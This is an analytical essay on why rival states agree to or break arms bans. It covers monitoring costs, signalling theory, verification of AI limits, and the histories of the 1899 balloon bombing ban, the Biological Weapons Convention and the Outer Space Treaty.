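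Biotechnology is in the dead zone, yet states banned biological weapons in 1972. Vaynman and Volpe count the treaty as support for their theory because it lacked adequate verification. That reading is too generous, because it lets both failed talks and a weak treaty confirm the prediction. The treaty looks more like the first row of the worked example. A government that sees little use for a weapon can ban it without inspectors, though it takes a risk if its rival sees more use for it.

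### Where does AI fall?

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to limit military AI will face "insurmountable" challenges, for two reasons. A military system may look the same as a civilian one from outside, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code, and both armies and businesses are likely to use AI for almost everything. They suggest agreeing on behaviour whose effects other states can observe, instead of on what states may develop or own. Under such an agreement, however, a state would discover a violation only after the damage was done.

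This forecast goes beyond their evidence. They excluded from their data technologies, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology of that kind. They also explain that states have little to gain from mutual restraint on most of the excluded technologies, so the absence of agreements on them is weak evidence about monitoring.

"AI" also covers things that differ greatly in how visible they are. An essay in War on the Rocks applies the two tests to biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and then to the computing power behind the most advanced AI models, which it concludes "sits uneasily between the cases". A training cluster contains thousands of advanced chips, so it is hard to hide, but nobody can tell from outside what the chips are calculating.

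On-site inspections could help verify compliance, but they could also expose sensitive information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of inspectors who visit a data centre to confirm how much computing power it holds and learn what security systems protect it. Research on verification also carries some risk, because methods for proving facts about a model could reveal properties its developers had not known about, and so help a rival improve its own models.

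Others are trying to reduce the trade-off with better tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and use. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make such rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile plant served the same purpose, but it only had to measure the size of a missile stage. An AI rule may depend on something much harder to measure.

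*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but argues that limits on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could work even if the trade-off were less than ideal. It argues more broadly that racing to superintelligence defeats the racer's own purposes. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a state that believed this would put G low, so a deal would need less monitoring. If a government expected to win the race and control the result, it would put G very high, and a deal would need much closer monitoring.

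### When do rivals negotiate?

In the model, each side knows how much the other would gain from the weapon. Real governments have to guess, and their guesses change. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that adversaries are most likely to make agreements when they become less sure about each other. The usual cause of this uncertainty is political upheaval in the rival country, such as a change of leader or mass protests.

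In this argument, the effect of upheaval depends on what a state previously believed about its rival. If it was confident that the rival would cheat, it had no reason to negotiate. Upheaval creates some chance that the rival has changed, which makes a deal worth trying, but only with intrusive inspections. Vaynman calls this risking. If the state was confident that its rival would show restraint, the two could rely on an informal understanding. Upheaval then gives them a reason to write it down and add some light reporting, which Vaynman calls hedging.

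The book's main example of risking is the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. On 10 September 1987, President Reagan's advisers met him in Miami and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate and how much verification to demand. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran-Contra scandal. The book's other cases are the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

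Hedging helps to explain the bans left out of the earlier model. If neither side wants a weapon today, a written ban requires little sacrifice and protects against a future government that might want it. The ban needs little monitoring as long as neither side wants the weapon.

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Not all were voluntary, since the total includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Political upheaval is common enough that a historian can find some before almost any treaty, so the statistical comparison with periods that produced no agreement matters more to the argument than the individual stories.

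### How value and monitoring combine

Military value and the difficulty of checking compliance are related obstacles to agreement, rather than competing explanations. The more a state would gain from a weapon, the more closely its rival has to check that it is complying. The technology determines how much the rival can see from outside and how much sensitive information inspections would expose.

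A ban on something neither side wants needs no inspectors, so it avoids the problem of checking compliance. The monitoring theory therefore also gives reason to expect such bans to be overrepresented among agreements, without relying on Gray's view of hostility. The two accounts differ over weapons that states want and that are easy to monitor. Gray's argument implies that hostile states will not limit these weapons, while Coe and Vaynman expect that they will. States limited battleships between the wars and missile launchers during the Cold War, which supports Coe and Vaynman, but they have not limited today's carriers or Chinese silos, which supports Gray.

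Negotiators can also make a ban easier to check by broadening it, but a broader ban does more economic harm. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. Spies could probably have checked compliance on their own, since they would not have had to tell army lorries from civilian ones, but the economic loss would have been enormous. Nuclear weapons present the same choice. A ban on producing nuclear material for weapons covers a few large, slow plants that are hard to disguise, but it may also restrict civilian industry. A ban only on turning existing material into bombs would spare those plants, but inspectors would have to search military bases for small workshops whose tests could pass for work on ordinary explosives.

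## Can a costless agreement tell one rival anything about the other?

Under both the tariff model and Coe and Vaynman's, a government has no reason to negotiate a ban on something nobody wants. A state might still sign one to reassure its rival that it has no aggressive plans, and the rival, if persuaded, might then arm less or stay calmer in a crisis.

A statement is cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. If a peaceful state and a hostile one would both sign a ban, a rival cannot tell from the signature which kind of state it faces.

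Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. Suppose a state sees an even chance that its rival is restrained and an even chance that it is expansionist. The rival signs a ban. The probability that it is restrained is now

P(restrained | signed) = 0.5r / (0.5r + 0.5e)

where r is the chance that a restrained state would sign and e is the chance that an expansionist one would. If both are certain to sign, r and e equal 1 and the probability stays at 0.5. If the ban deters expansionist states from signing 60 per cent of the time, e is 0.4, and the probability rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71.

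In that second case, 30 per cent of rivals refuse, and all of them are expansionist. The average belief across signers and refusers is still 0.5 (0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 0). A signature should therefore reassure a state only if a refusal would have alarmed it.

### Costless to whom?

A ban can be informative even if the signing state loses nothing by signing, provided that a hostile state would have minded the ban. A ban on missiles on the ocean floor fails this test if even an aggressive government would think them a waste of money. A ban on the equipment armies use to cross rivers might pass, because an invader needs much more of it than a state that only means to defend itself. The same test applies to any promise between rivals, including the understandings on AI between the United States and China.

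Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) compares theories of how governments judge an adversary's intentions. She notes that scholars expect agreements to reassure most when they limit offensive weapons and impose effective verification. Verification matters because a hostile state that can cheat safely will sign too, which pushes e back towards 1.

A costly signal is an act whose costs would deter a state with hostile plans from imitating it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make a message costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later, usually through punishment by their own public, if they fail to do what they said. Signing a militarily costless ban sinks little beyond the diplomats' time. It may tie hands, since a government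 that breaks a public treaty can expect criticism at home, but this penalty is weak where the government controls the press.

Andrew Kydd's model of reassurance deals with states that mistrust each other although both may be trustworthy. A state is trustworthy if it would rather return a rival's cooperation than exploit it. It can prove this by making a concession that leaves it vulnerable, as long as it will risk more for mutual cooperation than an untrustworthy state would. Yoder and Haynes (2020) found strong support for the model in laboratory experiments.

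Suppose winning the rival's trust is worth 6 to a trustworthy state and 4 to an untrustworthy one. Only the trustworthy state would make a concession that costs 5, so the rival could tell the two apart. Both would make a concession that costs 3, and neither would make one that costs 7. Both would also sign a ban that costs them nothing, so signing it would not show the rival which kind of state it faces.

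### When words are enough

Costless talk can still inform a listener, because the speaker may care how the listener reacts. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If she wants a job that matches her ability, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. If the harder job pays better and nobody can check her work, she claims high ability whatever the truth, so the employer ignores her claim. A promise of peaceful intentions usually resembles the second case, because a hostile state wants to seem peaceful to its rival just as much as a peaceful state does.

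*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests partly overlap with the listener's can communicate, but only roughly. Suppose a state plans to build between 0 and 100 missiles, and its rival considers every number equally likely. The state wants the rival to underestimate the total by 10, so that it neither provokes the rival nor looks weak. The rival can't trust an exact figure, because the state would understate it.

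The state can still credibly say "few" or "many" if the rival takes "few" to mean under 70 missiles, with an average of 35, and "many" to mean over 70, with an average of 85. A state planning 60 missiles wants the rival to believe it plans 50, which is closer to 35 than to 85, so it says "few". A state planning 80 wants the rival to believe it plans 70, which is closer to 85, so it says "many". If the state wanted the rival to underestimate its plans by 25 or more, even these two words would carry no information.

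Concern for later diplomacy can also keep a state honest. Anne Sartori argues that states hesitate to bluff because a rival that catches them will doubt their word in future disputes. By the same logic, a government that expects to need diplomacy for decades has some reason not to sign a ban it means to break, though a government planning a war next year has much less.

Markets may sometimes make a leader's bare statement of intent credible. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the British Journal of Political Science, argues that this can happen when companies respond to the statement with expensive changes. That can't help much with a ban on weapons that no company makes.

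Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes a case that he thinks reputation cannot explain. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied that it could not guarantee its neutrality, and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. The exchange was private, so voters could not punish the German government for backing down later, and the wording was too vague for anyone to call it a bluff. Russia still believed the reply, and from then on expected Germany to support Austria. Trager argues that the answer risked a breach with Russia, and that Germany would not have taken that risk if it cared little about Austria.

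This mechanism works well for threats because a threat gives the other side reason to arm, find allies or strike first. A promise of good behaviour encourages the other side to relax, which is what a hostile state would want. Trager's argument therefore gives a state little reason to feel reassured when its rival signs a costless ban. It better explains why refusing to sign one might be informative.

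### What a refusal reveals

A restrained state loses no military option by accepting a costless ban, so if it refuses, its rival will wonder why. It may have innocent reasons, such as dislike of inspectors, pressure from exporters or national pride. Suppose 20 per cent of restrained states refuse for such reasons, along with 60 per cent of expansionist ones. If the rival initially sees a 0.5 probability that the state is restrained, a refusal lowers that to 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, rather than to zero, as it would if restrained states never refused. A signature raises it only to about 0.67.

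A state may also refuse in order to look tough. Weisiger points out that advocates of arms control in Washington, Beijing and Moscow must worry that the other side will expect concessions if they seem eager to negotiate. The more Americans stress the importance of a hotline, he adds, the more useful China may find it not to answer their calls.

The absence of a refusal is weaker evidence than a refusal, because a state with a secret plan often does better to keep quiet. In Trager's model, some determined states hide their resolve so they can catch the other side unprepared, even when revealing it would have prevented a war.

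When Germany left the League of Nations and the international disarmament conference in 1933, many British officials concluded that it meant to change Europe's borders, though they expected its demands to be limited. The episode is an imperfect example of a state rejecting a costless agreement, because the arms limits under discussion would have cost Germany something.

In July 1937 Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, said he was disinclined to believe that Germany had aggressive intentions towards Britain unless it broke the naval agreement of 1935. But that agreement let Germany build up to 35 per cent of British tonnage, which its shipyards would need years to reach. Hitler gave up almost nothing by keeping it, so Henderson was wrong to treat his compliance as evidence of good faith. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, after German troops had already occupied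 Prague.

Negotiators may learn more from the exemptions a state seeks in a ban than from its signature. Each exemption takes bargaining time and goodwill, so a state has reason to insist only on those it values. When the United States refused to demilitarise the seabed completely, Soviet officials could infer that it valued some military use of the seabed. The many exceptions in the blinding-laser protocol likewise show how much armies wanted to keep their range-finders and guidance lasers.

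The exemptions a state seeks are better evidence of its priorities than of its intentions. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of seabed weapons they had no plan to build, so a rival that took their objections as proof of a secret programme would have been wrong.

### Agreeing on a rule

Rivals sometimes need a common rule more than they need information about each other. Thomas Schelling gave the example of two people who plan to meet in New York but forget to say where. Many people would choose Grand Central Station because they would expect the other person to choose it. Neither has to prove good intentions, since neither gains by going somewhere else.

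Farrell and Rabin add that people who can talk will do even better by naming a more convenient place. They call a message like "I'm going to the Italian restaurant" self-committing, because the speaker will want to go there once she thinks the listener believes her. It is also self-signalling, because she wants the listener to believe it only if it is true.

A costless ban can help in the same way. Two navies with no interest in arming the seabed still need to agree where the ban begins, or one may mistake work the other is allowed to do near its own coast for a violation. In 1969 the American draft of the seabed treaty started the ban 3 miles from shore and the Soviet draft started it at 12. The treaty settled on 12, and that line was useful whether or not either side learned anything about the other's character.

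Coordination is much harder when each side fears the other. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with two hunters who can catch a stag together, which is worth 9 to each. A hunter who chases rabbits instead gets 8 if the other goes after the stag and 7 if both chase rabbits. One who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. If p is the chance that the other hunter goes after the stag, joining in pays only if

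9p ≥ 8p + 7(1 − p)

which means that p must be at least 7/8, or 87.5 per cent.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that talk cannot supply that confidence, because each hunter wants the other to hunt the stag whatever she plans to do herself. Farrell and Rabin find the argument forceful but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. Two states that would each build a weapon only out of fear are in the hunters' position. If their payoffs matched the hunters', raising each side's confidence from 50 to 71 per cent would not make restraint safe. A truly costless ban avoids this problem, because neither state would build the weapon even if the other did.

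### The troop cuts of 1988

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. Signalling theorists often treat the speech as a turning point, because a state planning to invade western Europe would hardly have given up so many soldiers. If costly signals work as the theory says, American opinions of Soviet intentions should have improved soon afterwards.

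Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, finds that Reagan and the incoming president, George H. W. Bush, correctly understood Gorbachev's speech as reassurance. But Bush began to change his assessment of Soviet intentions only when he met Gorbachev at Malta, a year later. Bowen attributes the delay largely to a belief that Gorbachev had made himself so vulnerable at home that opponents might overthrow him. Even a costly act can show what a leader wants without showing what his successor will want. The worry about a successor was reasonable, and hard-liners did try to remove Gorbachev in August 1991.

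Gorbachev also had to carry out the cuts. According to Yarhi-Milo, American views of the military balance did not change until late 1989, after the first reductions. The theory can allow for some of this delay, because an announced cut is only a promise until the troops leave.

An earlier Soviet cut had even less effect. In January 1960 Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would reduce Soviet forces to about 2.4 million. CIA director Allen Dulles understood that Khrushchev was relying on missiles instead of soldiers and that the civilian economy needed the resources. The Eisenhower administration had long called the huge Soviet army a grave threat, but it now concentrated on the missiles and thought no better of Soviet intentions. Bowen finds this shift curious, but the officials had a point, because a state that replaces soldiers with missiles gives up less than one that only cuts soldiers.

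Bowen's own theory is that observers look for signs that a foreign leader has risked his political position, for example by defying his army. Most costless bans would do badly on that test, since few generals would oppose giving up a weapon they don't want. The seabed treaty is an exception because the Joint Chiefs opposed it. Their opposition might have made the American offer more convincing to Moscow if Moscow had known about it.

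### What leaders and intelligence agencies looked at

Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to find out what evidence governments use to judge an adversary's intentions. The documents covered British judgements of Nazi Germany and American judgements of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. In all three cases, intelligence agencies inferred intentions mainly from the adversary's weapons. Political leaders seldom did, relying more on the adversary's conduct and their own impressions of its leaders.

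Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had largely changed their minds about Soviet intentions by mid-1988, months before Gorbachev announced the troop cuts. Costly Soviet moves helped persuade them, including Gorbachev's concessions on missiles in Europe, the start of the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and his proposals for competitive elections. But Reagan also gave great weight to his private conversations with Gorbachev at four summits. He was also impressed when people whose names he had given Gorbachev began to receive permits to leave the Soviet Union, although Moscow gave up little by granting them.

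Neville Chamberlain relied on his personal impression of Hitler. After they met in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed a man who "could be relied upon when he had given his word". Six months later Hitler broke his assurances and occupied Prague.

Chamberlain's trust shows that a costless promise can influence a government that ought to ignore it. It is not evidence that such promises carry information, because Yarhi-Milo does not ask whether observers judged their adversaries correctly. If the same habits hold elsewhere, an intelligence agency that counts weapons will give a costless ban little weight, while a leader may be much impressed by the person they negotiated with.

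These findings support the objection that governments interpret signals according to what they already believe. Bayes' rule allows for some of this, because two officials who start with different beliefs can both learn from the same signal and still disagree. If they put the chance that a rival is restrained at 0.1 and 0.9, and both see it sign the ban that deters 60 per cent of expansionist states, their estimates rise to about 0.22 and 0.96.

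Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, is harder to fit into this account because he does not seem to have changed his view at all. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had abandoned its "long-term aggressive designs". American intelligence agencies had been almost as sceptical in 1987 and 1988, when they regarded Gorbachev's initiatives as a tactic to hold back Western arms programmes while the Soviet economy recovered. On that view an expansionist Soviet Union would have made the same concessions, so e was close to 1 and the concessions carried almost no information, however much they cost. This reading was plausible, since Gorbachev did need to save money, and a hostile state short of money might also have cut its army and planned to rebuild it later.

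## What happened when a costless ban became costly to keep?

When a state gives up nothing militarily by signing a ban, its signature is weak evidence of what it will do if the banned weapon later becomes worth having. Bombs dropped from balloons (banned in 1899), nuclear weapons in orbit (1967) and biological weapons (1972) all later became worth having for at least some member states. Most of the great powers declined to renew the balloon ban, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons. The ban on orbital weapons seems to have held so far, although Washington accuses Russia of preparing to break it.

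### Bombs from balloons

In 1899 Russia asked the first Hague peace conference for a permanent ban on dropping explosives from balloons or by similar means. Armies had found little use for the method. Austria had floated bombs towards besieged Venice in 1849, and the wind carried some of them back over Austrian lines. In *Aerial Bombardment*, a legal history, Royse (1928) found no record of any attack from a balloon, or even a test, between 1854 and the conference.

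A subcommittee voted for the permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded the conference to limit it to five years. Crozier argued that existing balloons were so inaccurate that their bombs would hurt bystanders without helping the attacker, so nobody lost anything by renouncing them. He thought a steerable airship might be more accurate, and that the delegates should not permanently prohibit a weapon none of them had used. The French military delegate also expected better balloons to become a lawful means of war. The Russian delegate wanted the ban to last at least ten years but gave way to make the vote unanimous.

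The United States and Russia both had reasons to think about better aircraft. A US Army board had given the scientist Samuel Langley $50,000 towards a flying machine that could carry a man, and Royse suspects that this influenced Crozier. Russia had rejected an airship it had ordered from France, and an inventor whose airship failed in St Petersburg had gone on to build a better one in Germany. A permanent ban would have stopped other countries from using machines that Russia seemed unable to make. Royse infers these motives mainly from the timing. If he is right, the ban Russia proposed would eventually have held its rivals back militarily, and Crozier's amendment prevented that.

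The declaration was easy to escape even before it expired. Under the text in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, any member could leave on a year's notice. The ban applied only in wars between members, and stopped applying if a non-member joined the fighting. It expired in September 1905, and no ban was in force when the second Hague conference met in 1907.

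By then the Wright brothers had flown, and France and Germany had steerable airships. Belgium proposed renewing the ban. Its delegate wanted to refute the charge that states had accepted it in 1899 only because the weapon was useless, but the result did more to confirm the charge, because France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia were not among the 27 of 44 states that signed. Austria-Hungary signed but did not ratify, which left Britain and the United States as the only great powers to accept the ban fully, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*.

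The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) explains this split by what each country had to lose. Britain and the United States had almost no military aircraft, and Britain feared attack from the air. France led the world in military aviation. Russia had wanted a permanent ban eight years earlier, but it was now expanding its air programme and voted against renewal.

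France also objected on principle. Its delegate, Louis Renault, pointed out that an army could lawfully destroy an arsenal with cannon, and he saw no reason to forbid the same attack from a balloon. The conference adopted a French proposal that outlawed bombarding undefended towns "by any means whatever". That rule protected some civilians on paper and let states keep their aircraft. But delegates never settled whether an unfortified town with an arsenal counted as undefended. Warren (2022) recounts that governments routinely cited such doubts to justify bombing cities in the First World War.

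The renewed ban restrained almost nobody. Italian airmen dropped bombs on Turkish forces in Libya in 1911. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, published in an American law journal, explained that the declaration bound neither country because Turkey had signed it but Italy had not. In August 1914 German pilots bombed Paris. Britain had ratified the ban but Germany had not, so Britain was free to bomb too. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration was not binding and that the United States would not observe it.

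The ban is still formally in force, because it was to last until the end of a third Hague conference, which never met. The United States and China are both still parties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) lists China's ratification in 1909. For most of a century the ban hardly mattered, since the great powers had better ways to deliver bombs. In 2025 Ukraine sent balloons carrying explosives to attack Russian oil refineries. In April 2026 an American military lawyer, writing for the Lieber Institute, recommended that the United States formally withdraw so that it could use such balloons.

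Royse concluded from the record up to 1928 that no state in modern history had voluntarily curbed an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. This is the absolute version of the sceptics' claim, and the 1987 treaty on missiles in Europe is a later counterexample. But the balloon ban fits the claim well, because the states that kept the ban in 1907 were mostly those with the least use for the weapon.

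### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked Moscow for nothing in return.

Nixon's decision followed the government's first full review of the subject in more than 15 years, and the Pentagon was divided over it. Laird, the defence secretary, wanted to treat chemical and biological weapons separately. According to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, he told his staff that the usual abbreviation, CBW, lumped together two programmes. Separating them made it easier to give up one and keep the other.

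Civilian analysts thought germs a poor weapon for a superpower. Infected soldiers could fight for days before falling ill, a change of wind could carry the disease to friendly troops, and the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option, as they had with the seabed. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s gave them some evidence, suggesting that aircraft could spread disease across a very large area. Scientists outside the Pentagon thought the case for a ban was stronger if the weapons worked, because a cheap means of mass killing would help weak states more than a country with a large nuclear arsenal.

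The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Nixon sent it to the Senate that August, predicting that it would "enhance the security of the United States" (quoted in Byron, 2012, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, Nixon Foundation). The convention took effect in March 1975. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but they may keep germs and toxins for protective or other peaceful purposes, with no numerical limit on the amount.

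The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted this partly because they had decided to give up the weapons whatever Moscow did. They would probably have bargained harder over inspections if the treaty had required the United States to give up something it still wanted. Because it didn't, they had little reason to prepare for the day when someone wanted the weapons.

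The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and it expanded that work after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. At about that time, scientists in California learned to move genes between organisms, and the Soviet biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that the new methods could produce better weapons. From 1973 the government built a network of ostensibly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. Together with the army's laboratories, it eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

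### What did the ban cost Moscow?

The most direct testimony about Soviet thinking comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a senior diplomat who defected in 1978. He recalled in his memoirs that the defence ministry refused to give up its programme but did not object to signing the treaty, because without international controls nobody would know. On this account, Soviet leaders thought they gave up almost nothing by signing, because they never meant to comply. Defectors' memoirs deserve some suspicion, but the expansion that followed is hard to explain if the leadership had intended to keep the treaty.

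Some Soviet officials also seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and arms negotiator, later described an operation in which double agents working for the FBI fed Moscow false reports about secret American weapons research. Garthoff thought the reports might have encouraged the Soviet programme. If so, Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapon partly because they thought the Americans had it. A ban that both sides kept could then have benefited them, but without inspections each side had to rely on the other's assurances.

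It is not entirely clear whether the treaty helped hide the Soviet programme. The exemption for peaceful work let Biopreparat pass as a pharmaceutical and vaccine business, and foreigners had no right to inspect it. But Soviet laboratories had been secret before the treaty. Nixon had also ended the American programme more than two years before anyone signed, so the Soviet Union did not use the treaty to trick the United States into disarming. The treaty did give Moscow credit for restraint it was not showing, and it may have made Western governments slower to suspect a violation.

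Secrecy also made the weapons less useful, because the Soviet Union could not threaten anyone with a weapon it denied having. It therefore never gained the leverage that cheats seek in Coe and Vaynman's model. The programme makes more sense as preparation for war, or as a source of money and prestige for the scientists and officers who ran it, and probably all of these motives contributed.

The treaty did give other governments a rule to invoke. After Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, British and American leaders pressed Gorbachev about a specific violation. Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work in 1992. The accusations continued, and *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) traces them through the annual reports of the State Department, where Ford was then an assistant secretary. In 2005 the department judged that Russia still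 had an offensive programme. By 2010 it reported no sign that Russian research had a forbidden purpose, but could not tell whether Russia had disposed of everything it inherited. Since 2021 it has again accused Russia of having an offensive programme.

These reports come from an interested party, and at least one early charge did not hold up well. In 1984 the department also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins used in war, but outside scientists later found that much of the supposed "yellow rain" poison in South-East Asia was bee droppings. The evidence for the main Soviet programme is far stronger, because Russian officials and former participants confirmed it.

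*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) treats the convention as an example of an agreement that may be impossible to verify and certain to be violated but still useful for setting international norms. This is a notable concession from the National Institute for Public Policy, a major source of scepticism about arms control. It also exposes a gap in the sceptics' argument, since a ban can fail to restrain its most dangerous member and still discourage others. It is much harder to establish how many states the convention has discouraged.

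The convention still has no inspection system. Its members spent years drafting one, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, objecting that inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger defence and trade secrets. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system. An AI system might help sort through scientific papers, purchases and satellite images, but these would seldom show whether a plant was making vaccines or weapons.

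### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth or to station them elsewhere in space. The United States and the Soviet Union had already endorsed this rule in a UN resolution of October 1963. A bomb in orbit was an unattractive weapon because it would pass over a given target only at certain times, so a commander might have to wait hours to use it. Crews could not easily repair it, and a malfunction could drop it on the wrong country. A missile in a silo was cheaper, more accurate and available at any moment.

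The treaty does not restrict nuclear missiles that pass through space on the way to a target, conventional weapons in orbit, or weapons fired at satellites from the ground. It gives states access to one another's bases on the Moon but no right to inspect a satellite before launch or in orbit. General Wheeler of the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty before the Senate but wanted better ways to detect weapons in orbit.

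While diplomats were negotiating the ban, the Soviet Union was testing a missile that came very close to violating it. An ordinary intercontinental missile follows a high arc over the Arctic, where American radars were positioned to detect it. The new missile would put its warhead into a low orbit, then fire a braking rocket to bring it down before it completed one orbit. It could approach the United States from the south, where the country had few radars. Engineers called this a fractional orbital bombardment system.

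Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, revealed the system in November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect. He said it did not violate the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit and the tests did not appear to involve nuclear warheads. The first reason is open to dispute, since an object moving at orbital speed is arguably in orbit even if it comes down early. The second is enough to clear the Soviet Union, because on any reading the treaty forbids placing a nuclear weapon in orbit, and the tests used only dummies.

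The Soviet Union deployed 18 fractional-orbit missiles from 1969 and retired them by 1983. They were less accurate than the ordinary version of the same missile and carried a smaller warhead. Their main advantage shrank once American satellites could detect launches from anywhere in the Soviet Union. The missiles were therefore already losing value when Moscow agreed to ban them explicitly in the SALT II treaty of 1979, which was never ratified.

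The idea returned in the summer of 2021, when China tested a vehicle that, according to American officials, travelled around the world before gliding down towards a target. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. Such a weapon could avoid missile defences by approaching from an unexpected direction, which makes it more attractive now that the United States plans a much larger defensive system, announced in January 2025. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty allows as long as they don't carry nuclear warheads.

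### The alleged Russian weapon

In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing a weapon to attack satellites, and officials told reporters that it would carry a nuclear device. The administration said Russia had not yet deployed the weapon and that putting it in orbit would violate the Outer Space Treaty. President Putin denied any such plan.

The military case for a nuclear anti-satellite weapon differs from the case for the orbital bombs of the 1960s. Radiation from an American nuclear test 400 km above the Pacific in 1962 disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit. Thousands of satellites are now in low orbit, including the Starlink network that Ukrainian forces rely on. Shooting them down one at a time would take too long, but a nuclear explosion might damage many at once. It would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites, so the weapon would suit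 a state that depends on space less than its enemy, or one that is already losing a war.

In April 2024 the United States and Japan put a resolution to the Security Council that repeated the treaty's ban and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia called the resolution a political stunt and argued that the Council should oppose all weapons in space. Russia's own draft to that effect won seven votes in May, two short of the nine needed.

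Russia's veto is suspicious, as the refusal of a costless ban usually is, but not conclusive. The vetoed text went further than the treaty, which forbids placing such weapons in orbit but does not mention developing them, and Russia had pressed for a wider ban on space weapons for years. That wider ban would also have suited Russia, because it would have covered American interceptors in orbit but not ground-launched weapons like the one Russia used to destroy one of its own satellites in 2021.

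American officials linked the programme to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched into an unusual, high-radiation orbit in February 2022. Russia said the satellite was for testing electronics, and American officials did not claim that it carried a nuclear weapon. In April 2025, satellite-tracking companies reported that it had been spinning, perhaps out of control. The United States has not published the intelligence behind its accusation, so outsiders cannot judge how far the project has gone. The treaty remains in force after the end of New START, and neither Russia nor the United States is known to have given notice to leave it.

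### Why the outcomes differed

| | Balloon declaration | Biological Weapons Convention | Outer Space Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Five years, then renewed without most great powers | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Notice needed to leave | One year | Three months | One year |
| What rivals can see | Any bombing, at once | Very little | The satellite, but not whether it carries a warhead |
| Investment when signed | Early experiments with airships | A large Soviet programme; the American one had ended | A Soviet fractional-orbit missile in testing |
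| Result | Most great powers declined to renew | The Soviet Union violated it in secret | No known violation; the United States alleges preparation for one |

Because the balloon ban had a short term, it had expired by 1907, and France and Germany could change their minds without breaking a promise. A permanent ban would have forced them to withdraw publicly or break it. Embarrassment might have delayed them for a while, but probably not for long once war came. Crozier's amendment also had a benefit that its critics overlook, because the 1907 vote showed which states wanted to bomb from the air, seven years before most of them did.

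The Soviet Union could have left the biological weapons ban with three months' notice, but it cheated instead, because leaving would have alarmed its rivals and might have revived the American programme. Cheating carried little risk as long as nobody could inspect its laboratories. Exit terms matter most when a state expects to be caught cheating, because otherwise it does not have to choose between leaving and complying.

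Russia does not yet face that choice in space. It can develop a nuclear anti-satellite weapon on the ground without breaking the treaty, and would have to withdraw from the treaty or break it only when it launched the weapon. Other states would see the launch but might not know what the rocket carried. They would have more warning than they had of the Soviet germ programme, but less than they would want when deciding how to respond.

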